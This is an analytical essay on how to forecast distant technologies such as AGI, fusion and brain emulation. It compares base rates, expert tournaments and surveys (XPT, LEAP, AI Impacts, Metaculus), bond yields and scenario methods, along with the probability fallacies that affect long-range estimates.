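Karnofsky thinks no view of the long-run future is ordinary enough to be a safe default. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he considers the views that humanity will spread through the galaxy soon, that it will take much longer, and that it will never happen. If expansion takes 100,000 years and the resulting civilization lasts a billion, everyone alive today belongs to roughly the first 0.02% of human history. Stagnation would also make our time unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history combined, so if growth is about to end for good, we live close to the only such burst there will ever be.

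This is a good answer to people who reject a scenario merely because it sounds like science fiction. But it can't support a date for that scenario, because someone can agree that the next 10,000 years will be extraordinary and still expect the next fifty to be much like the last fifty.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky reasons that if there is a 10% chance that a stable galaxy-wide civilization will begin within the next hundred centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He puts the chance that ours is the most important century at 15% to 30%, and accepts that he must justify the gap. By the formula above, he needs a Bayes factor between 180 and 430.

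The size of the burden depends mostly on the starting point. The first three rows of this table are about whether we live at the decisive time, and the last is only about whether a technology arrives:

| Starting point | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a hundred trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Jeffreys prior over 2,000 centuries (Ord's approach) | 1 in 4,000 | 440 |
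| 10% spread over a hundred centuries (Karnofsky) | 1 in 1,000 | 110 |
| Past research effort, for AGI by 2100 (Davidson) | 20% | none |

On MacAskill's account, people who say we live at the hinge of history bear a burden of proof that informal argument can hardly meet. They also bear that burden under the Jeffreys prior and on Karnofsky's account, but strong evidence about a particular technology could meet it. On Davidson's account, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 needs no extra evidence, and the burden falls on anyone who calls it practically impossible. Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the organization that published Davidson's report, gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Raising a probability from 20% to two-thirds requires multiplying the odds by 8.

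Skeptics sometimes propose a different base rate, the share of past AI predictions that failed. Karnofsky replies that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the early 1980s boom was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. If so, the record contains one long period of overconfidence rather than a string of independent failures, so it is a weaker reason to dismiss later forecasts.

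For a technology like fusion, forecasters need evidence to move the starting probability in either direction, but the evidence doesn't have to be very strong. Raising the estimate from 7% to 50% takes evidence about twelve times as likely if fusion is on its way as if it isn't. Lowering it from 7% to 1% takes evidence eight times as likely if fusion isn't on its way as if it is.

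## Expert panels, surveys and market prices

A starting probability taken from base rates leaves out most of what specialists know about a technology. Researchers try to collect that knowledge by asking panels of experts for probabilities, and economists look for it in bond prices, where investors risk their own money. Panels have produced many estimates for 2100, but these depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

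### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most ambitious panel on dates this distant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, split roughly evenly between superforecasters and experts on the main threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

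Participants first forecast individually. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups and forecast again. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the mixed teams debated and revised their forecasts. Finally, everyone read another team's arguments before making last changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, the prizes went to people who best predicted what other participants would say.

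These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Extinction here includes a fall in population to below 5,000, and the last row compares superforecasters with AI experts only.

The superforecasters were less doubtful about the technology itself. They gave a median chance of 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and 75% that he would say so by 2100. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the experts' figure for 2100 could be at most a third higher, whereas their figure for extinction from AI was eight times higher. The two groups therefore disagreed most about the effects of AI, and that disagreement matters little to someone who wants only a date for AGI.

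The organizers had hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but it did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, moved neither side much. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

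The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts only weakly supports that explanation, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should be much more worried about 2100 than about 2024. The misjudgment of other people's views is better evidence, because it was a mistake whatever AI turns out to do.

A smaller follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 22 people who disagreed about AI, had much the same result. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. But their median estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, the part of a scenario that experts have the least basis for predicting.

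### Grading the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

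Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

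Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. So a panel's median deserves more weight than any one member's opinion, but at horizons of two or three years it added little beyond what extending the current trend would provide.

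The tournament was also designed to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. The results suggest they don't, since the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Without a correlation, nobody can use these results to choose between 0.38% and 3%. But the test was too weak to show that skill is irrelevant to long-range questions, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. The questions about 2030 will provide a second test. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and experts gave 9%.

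### The LEAP panel and its date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

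Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8. A quarter of 80% is 20%, which divides the experts' forecast into five equal parts:

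| When panelists agree that AGI exists | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% |

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance that AGI arrives before 2050, 40% that it arrives between 2050 and 2100, and 20% that it does not arrive by 2100. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore wrong, because by these estimates AGI is more likely to come later or not at all.

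The split is only approximate, because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. Suppose there are three experts. Ana gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving before 2050. Ben gives 80% and 20%, and Carla gives 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three experts' chances of AGI before 2050 are 86%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. With different experts, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. Getting the exact figure requires multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median.

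A footnote in the same post also defines AGI differently, as the first system to exceed top human performance on most non-physical work. That is in some ways a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Neither definition includes physical work, so the 80% is not a probability that machines will do every human job.

Asking what panelists will agree on also makes it easy to mistake the expected share of the panel for a probability. LEAP had earlier asked what share of panelists would pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the institute first reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is sure progress will be moderate, and expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for a scenario she thinks has no chance. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments on the Forecasting Research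 Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the chance of a majority.

The panel's medians also don't show how unsure its members are. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each made up roughly half of the total variation. Variances add, so if the two shares are equal, a range that covers both is wider than a typical expert's own range by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two). Anyone who relies on one expert should therefore widen that expert's range by about 40%.

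### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest edition of its survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2098. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56, but there should hardly be a gap at all, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

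Part of the reason may be what respondents read before they answered. In the 2023 survey, the occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job machines would take over last. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Also, only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows how much either difference matters.

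The survey also asks about dates in two ways. Half of the researchers say in how many years an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The rest say how likely it is within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. A consistent person would describe the same beliefs either way. In a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

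| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

On the task question, the forecast time until an even chance is twice as long when researchers are asked for a probability instead of a date. Researchers were assigned to the two versions at random, so the difference can't be because one group knew more. It may arise because people raise their probabilities too little as the period grows longer, as Tetlock's team found in its 25-year study.

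Even the choice of average changes the result. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has little confidence that it is better. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 80%. The mean is about 18% and the median is 2%. Answers about occupations were split in this way, with most people giving probabilities near zero for 2040 and 2060 and a minority giving much higher ones.

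When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions with equal weight, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The chance by 2048 was below 1% for a quarter of the researchers and above 60% for another quarter. Of seven papers he looked at that cited either question's date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and none gave only the later one. In the newest survey, the two dates are 2042 and 2098, and their midpoint is 2070. This crude average is a better summary than either date alone, because there is no good reason to think that one wording reveals people's real beliefs better than the other.

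The framing effect can be far larger for tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when people saw examples of other rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". People whose answers depend that much on how the question is asked don't have a stable probability in mind.

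Only about 10% of the researchers contacted for the AI Impacts survey replied. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. These people have seen the newest systems, but they also have money at stake in AI's success, so it is unclear whether including more of them would make the forecast dates more accurate.

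### Metaculus's questions for 2122

Metaculus has asked about years further ahead than any of these panels did. It asked forecasters to predict 30 statistics from the website Our World in Data, such as world population and energy use, for the years 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Anyone on the site could take part, and a separate group came from the most accurate 2% of its forecasters.

The design is better than most for measuring how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, because the same people answer the same question at five horizons. Only the first two dates have passed so far. The separate group did well on the number of objects launched into space in 2025, forecasting 4,300 when the actual number was 4,510. It expected about 19,000 deaths from terrorism that year, more than three times the number in the Global Terrorism Index. It also expected the largest AI training run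 to use 2.9 × 10^25 operations, but the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26, 17 times as many.

For 2122, forecasters expected a population of eight or nine billion, though some thought it could be as high as 20 billion. A list of median forecasts can make the future look tamer than the forecasters believe it will be. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that some new technology will make energy use ten times higher. The median forecast for energy use will still be close to the old trend, because the tenfold increase lies in the upper 30% of the distribution. The same would happen to every other statistic on the list, so a reader who looked only at the medians would miss the 30% chance of a transformed world.

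Some of the questions may also become impossible to resolve. One relies on the standard American series on the cost of sequencing a human genome, which ends in 2022.

### Forecasters underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had reached 94%.

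The forecasts for mathematics were the worst. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

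LEAP's panelists were too cautious as well. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

Not all forecasts were too low. A survey about AI progress in 2025 attracted people who expected it to be fast, and half of them thought AI would match people at all tasks by 2030. Their median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Todd also says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect so far on employment or GDP. The clear underestimates were therefore of test scores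 and revenue, while AI's effects on the wider economy have not come earlier than forecast.

Experts' estimates for AGI have been getting earlier, which is a good reason to move existing estimates somewhat earlier too, especially those from 2024 or before. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates, though it considered none of the groups especially reliable. In the AI Impacts surveys, the estimated date by which AI could do all tasks moved from 2061 to 2042 between 2016 and 2024. A forecaster who can predict that her estimate will be earlier next year should already have moved it. But the revisions may all be responses to one surprise, the success of large language models, so they don't show that the next revision will also be earlier.

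The finding would be a reason to bring forward the dates for fusion or brain emulation if forecasters generally underestimated technology, but their errors seem to depend on the technology. XPT participants underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture in the same exercise. Older forecasts were too pessimistic about the cost of solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power. Forecasters' underestimate of AI is therefore almost no evidence about their bias on fusion.

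A better argument for earlier dates is that AI could speed up research in other fields. This would help some technologies more than others. Mapping a brain takes an enormous amount of work tracing neurons in images, and software already does most of it. A fusion plant needs tritium, walls that survive years of neutron damage, and a decade or so of construction. Better software might improve the designs, but someone would still have to build and test them. A forecaster who accepts this argument should explicitly estimate how much time AI would save on each step, instead of making all her dates earlier by the same amount.

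### Paying for forecasts that nobody will live to grade

Forecasters try harder when they are paid for accuracy, but most people alive now won't live to collect a prize for being right about 2100. An ordinary betting market doesn't solve this problem, because few people would research a distant question for the profit it offers. Suppose a contract pays $1 if fusion power is on sale in 2070. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 44 years is worth about 12 cents today, so a contract with a 20% chance of paying is worth about 2.3 cents. Someone who thinks the true chance is 30% could gain about a cent per contract on average, and would have to wait until 2070 for the payment.

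Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, so the organizers can pay everyone the same week instead of waiting for the outcome. The organizers split forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. If one group's median probability for fusion by 2070 is 25%, someone in the other group who predicted 30% gets a penalty of (0.30 − 0.25)² = 0.0025, and someone who predicted 10% gets 0.0225.

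The method encourages honest forecasts if people expect the other group to be careful and well informed, because each person's best guess about the other group's forecast is then close to her best guess about the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in 2021 on questions whose answers could soon be checked. Forecasters paid by reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy.

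That result may not carry over to 2070. In the test, people could reasonably expect the other group to find most of the relevant facts. On a distant question, they may expect the others to share a popular mistake, and the scoring then rewards them for repeating it. A forecaster who knows something nobody else does would also lose money by using it. Once a panel has published a median, later panels can score well by copying it. XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, but the people most worried about AI still overestimated the other forecasts, so the reward didn't make everyone a good judge of other people's opinions.

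Self-resolving markets, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, try to make better use of private knowledge. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it does, the final forecast serves as the answer. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. The score for a forecast *p*, when the final forecast is *q*, is

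*q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose the forecast for fusion is 20% and Ana raises it to 40% after reading a new study of reactor walls. If the market closes at 50%, her forecast scores −0.71 and the previous one scores −0.92. At $100 a point, the difference earns her about $20. If the market closes at 10%, she loses about $19.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her number should contain more information than any earlier one. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if everyone else reports honestly, each person does best by reporting honestly too. But repeating the first number is also a stable outcome. If everyone expects the rest to repeat it, doing the same is the safest choice, and the market will close at that number. The design also relies on the last few forecasters to be careful, although their fee doesn't depend on it.

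Conditional trees link a distant event to earlier ones that people can check, so the forecast doesn't rest on opinion alone. For example, a forecaster estimating the chance of human brain emulation by 2080 might choose a complete map of a mouse brain by 2032 as an early indicator. She gives the map a 40% chance, and gives emulation by 2080 a 20% chance if the map exists by 2032 and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate must then be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. In 2032 she can be paid for the accuracy of her 40% forecast, and her estimate for 2080 should become either 20% or 5%. She can then add later indicators, such as one for 2045.

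Forecasters can also use these numbers to choose which indicators to watch. Here the estimate has a 40% chance of rising by 9 points and a 60% chance of falling by 6, an average change of 7.2 points. An indicator that would leave the estimate at 11% either way would be useless, however easy it was to check. In a 2024 study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, to find good indicators of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions for 2030 from these interviews were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

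A ninefold increase can still be small in absolute terms. In the 22-person follow-up to XPT, one of the best indicators would narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. The important conditional forecasts, the 20% and the 5%, also go ungraded, since nobody pays Ana or anyone else for them until 2080. A tree is still the most useful of the three methods for a planner, because it gives her dates on which she should change her mind.

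### What interest rates imply about AI

Prices of long-term bonds might contain a forecast that nobody had to ask for. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, interest rates after inflation would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract money. A standard formula for the real interest rate *r* is

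*r* = ρ + δ + θ × *g*

where ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth in what people consume, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, no risk of extinction and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate is 11%, and if instead the yearly chance of extinction rises to 5%, it is 8%.

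Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth, and that long-term rates were low in early 2023. They concluded that investors did not expect either kind of AI transformation within the next few decades.

A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose there is a probability *p* that before a bond matures, AI makes everyone either dead or so rich that the bond's payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth 1 − *p* times its normal price, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*, where *T* is the number of years to maturity:

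| Chance of transformation | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of an AI transformation within ten years would raise yields noticeably, so low ten-year yields are decent evidence that investors don't expect one. A 20% chance within thirty years would add less than one percentage point, which other influences could easily hide. Real yields on thirty-year American government bonds rose from slightly below zero in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025, mostly because central banks fought inflation and governments borrowed heavily. Nobody knows to within a point what the 2025 yield would have been without AI. If it would have been 1.5% rather than 2.5%, the chance that investors see of a transformation is 26% rather than zero.

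The calculation also assumes that everyone shares in the wealth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would save more, which pushes rates down. Investors also may not have thought about the question. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who sees the future more clearly could profit by betting on higher rates, and would be paid as soon as other investors noticed. This is a good reply for a transformation five years away, but if the transformation is expected in 2060, other investors might not notice for twenty years, and few fund managers could keep a losing bet that long.

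In a 2025 study, Andrews and Farboodi looked for a more direct reaction by measuring American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had made investors expect a transformation sooner, yields should have risen. In the standard model, a fall means that investors expected slower growth, or saw less chance of extinction or enormous wealth. The releases may have been less impressive than investors had expected. But there were only a few of them, and inflation figures, central bank decisions and other events also move bond yields over several weeks. The study is a reason to doubt that bond markets were increasingly pricing in an AI transformation in those years, but it can't establish what investors believe about 2050.

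Bond prices don't help forecast most other technologies. Cheap fusion, for example, would save consumers money but wouldn't change the world's growth rate enough to noticeably affect bond yields. Shares in fusion companies would be more informative, but their prices also depend on which company wins and how long its patents last.

There are hardly any markets to consult beyond thirty years. Britain has sold inflation-linked bonds that mature in about fifty years. Austria's hundred-year bond, due in 2120, lost more than half its price in 2022 as interest rates rose across Europe, although little had happened that year to change expectations about the twenty-second century. Traders who buy such bonds usually plan to sell them within a few years, so they care mostly about how interest rates will change before then.

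House prices are one of the few market measures of how people value the very distant future. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can own a home permanently or on a lease that ends after a fixed time, often 99 years or more. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found in 2015 that a home with a hundred-year lease sold for at least 10% less than an identical one owned permanently. Buyers of permanently owned homes were therefore paying at least a tenth of the price for the use of the home after the first hundred years. This suggests that they expected homes still to be worth having in a century, which is some evidence against a widespread belief in imminent catastrophe, but the price difference can't be turned into a probability for any particular technology.

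## Narrative scenarios and judgements of plausibility

Narrative scenarios explain how a future would come about, which forecasts from panels and market prices seldom do, but they usually don't include a numerical estimate. Readers often find scenarios more convincing than a bare forecast, partly for reasons unrelated to how likely the story is.

### How planners write scenarios

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" from film-making into defence planning at RAND in the 1950s. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener began with a "surprise-free" projection that continued the main trends of the time, and then wrote variations on it. They did not expect the surprise-free version to come true, since a third of a century without surprises would itself be surprising. (The list of innovations that later judges graded was a separate part of the book.)

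The oil company Shell adapted the method for business. Pierre Wack, who led the work in the early 1970s, separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. As an example of the first, he said that heavy rain on the upper Ganges will flood the cities downstream within days. Before the oil shock of late 1973, his team wrote stories in which the oil-producing countries forced up the price. This success made the method famous, but it is only one case. The team had also written stories without a price shock, although it argued that these would require several miracles.

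Shell's approach developed into a standard method called Intuitive Logics. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. Suppose a grid company wants scenarios for fusion power in 2070. Its planners list the driving forces, such as interest rates and public attitudes to nuclear power, and draw arrows showing which affects which. They group the forces into clusters that each lead to one outcome, such as the cost of building a fusion plant. For each outcome they choose two extremes that still seem plausible, such as construction costs of $3,000 and $15,000 a kilowatt. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and importance and keep the top two.

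If the two uncertainties are the cost of fusion plants and the cost of storing solar power, their extremes can combine in four ways, from cheap fusion with cheap storage to expensive fusion with expensive storage. The planners describe each combination and write a story about how it came about. The number of stories depends on the number of uncertainties, not on evidence about outcomes, so a third uncertainty would produce eight. The stories also leave out the middle values, which may be more likely than any of the extremes.

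A scenario's parts must also fit together. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as a substitute for checking a story against facts, which nobody can do for 2070. In one method, cross-impact balance analysis, experts rate how strongly each development would encourage or hinder each of the others, and a computer searches for combinations whose developments support one another. Six factors with three possible values each give 729 combinations, too many to check by intuition. Researchers who reconstructed the emissions storylines that the IPCC published in 2000 found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set omitted several fully consistent scenarios.

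Kosow also asks for traceability, meaning that outsiders can follow how the assumptions led to the story. Writers often leave their assumptions unstated, and computer models can contain hundreds that nobody has fully documented. A forecaster who can't find the assumptions can't adjust the story when one of them fails. But even a consistent and traceable story can be very unlikely, such as an account of 2070 in which fusion plants cost $1,000 a kilowatt.

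### Why many practitioners refuse to give probabilities

Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities have to add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen in fifty years. A forecaster can complete the list by adding a category for "something else". She might give each of her four stories 15% and leave 40% for futures she has not thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues object that acknowledging unknown outcomes doesn't stop them from surprising us. That is true and a good reason to keep looking for more outcomes, but the extra category still lets the probabilities add up to 100%.

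A more technical objection is that a detailed story has practically no chance of coming true exactly as written. A forecaster can usefully give a probability only to the family of futures that resemble it, and someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. In the fusion example, the planners could replace the corners with ranges, such as plants costing more or less than $7,000 a kilowatt. The four families would then cover every future in which fusion plants exist, and a forecaster could give each a probability.

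Practitioners also worry that managers who see probabilities will prepare only for the most likely scenario. This is a sensible reason to keep probabilities out of a workshop, but analysts can still estimate them.

The future depends partly on what people choose, and some scenario exercises are meant to influence those choices. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an American project that developed plausible visions of a world with nanotechnology, asked the public which they preferred, and used the answers to refine the visions. This process may help people decide what research to support, but the resulting visions are poor evidence of what will happen because preferences have shaped them.

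Other scholars of scenario planning think planners need not choose between plausibility and probability, and some scenario methods require probabilities. A planner can use plausibility to collect a wide range of scenarios and probability to compare them. Using both seems right for technology in 2070, because a planner who refuses to weight her scenarios will still weight them implicitly when she divides her budget.

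### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a condition to a prediction can never make it more probable, but people often judge as if it could. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the second prediction could come true only if the first did.

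In a similar test, one group of students gave a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

The invasion and the earthquake provide causes for what follows, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. Each person saw only one version of the question, just as people usually read a scenario without a shorter version to compare it with. To explain how brain emulation transformed the economy, a writer has to add causes, companies and dates, and each addition makes the story less probable even though it makes it more believable.

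Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a health survey, 65% of people made the mistake when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 people. Forecasters can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures a story would come true, although imagined futures are not a real sample.

The arithmetic is harsh on long stories. A scenario with eight steps at 80% each has a chance of only 0.8^8, or 17%.

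### When multiplying gives too low a number

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but 50% was probably too low for the later stages, because a candidate who had already survived four stages would be strong and have a much better than even chance at the fifth. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People estimate the later steps as if they started from today's world, instead of one in which the earlier steps have already happened.

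Steps can also depend on a common cause. Suppose brain emulation requires eight advances, and each is easier if AI becomes very good at biological research, which has a 50% chance. Each advance has a 95% chance if AI becomes that good and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Taken alone, each advance has an 80% chance. But the chance of all eight is the average of 0.95^8 and 0.65^8, which is 35%, about twice the 17% from multiplying the 80% figures. Each success is evidence that AI has become good at biological research, so after seven successes the eighth advance has a 93% chance.

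A story also describes only one route to its ending. If there are three independent routes to brain emulation, each with a 16.8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^3, or 42%. Real routes usually overlap, and if all three share their first four steps and differ only in the last four, the chance falls to 33%.

A forecaster who judges a story as a whole will probably overestimate how likely it is, while one who splits it into many steps and multiplies their probabilities will probably underestimate how likely its ending is. Making both estimates and investigating the difference is safer than relying on either one.

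### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches the estimate in its title by multiplying ten probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale.

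This table lists their estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows invented estimates for a more optimistic reader:

| Step by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A more optimistic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 80% |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | 80% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 50% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 80% |
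| Enough chips and power | 46% | 70% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 97% |
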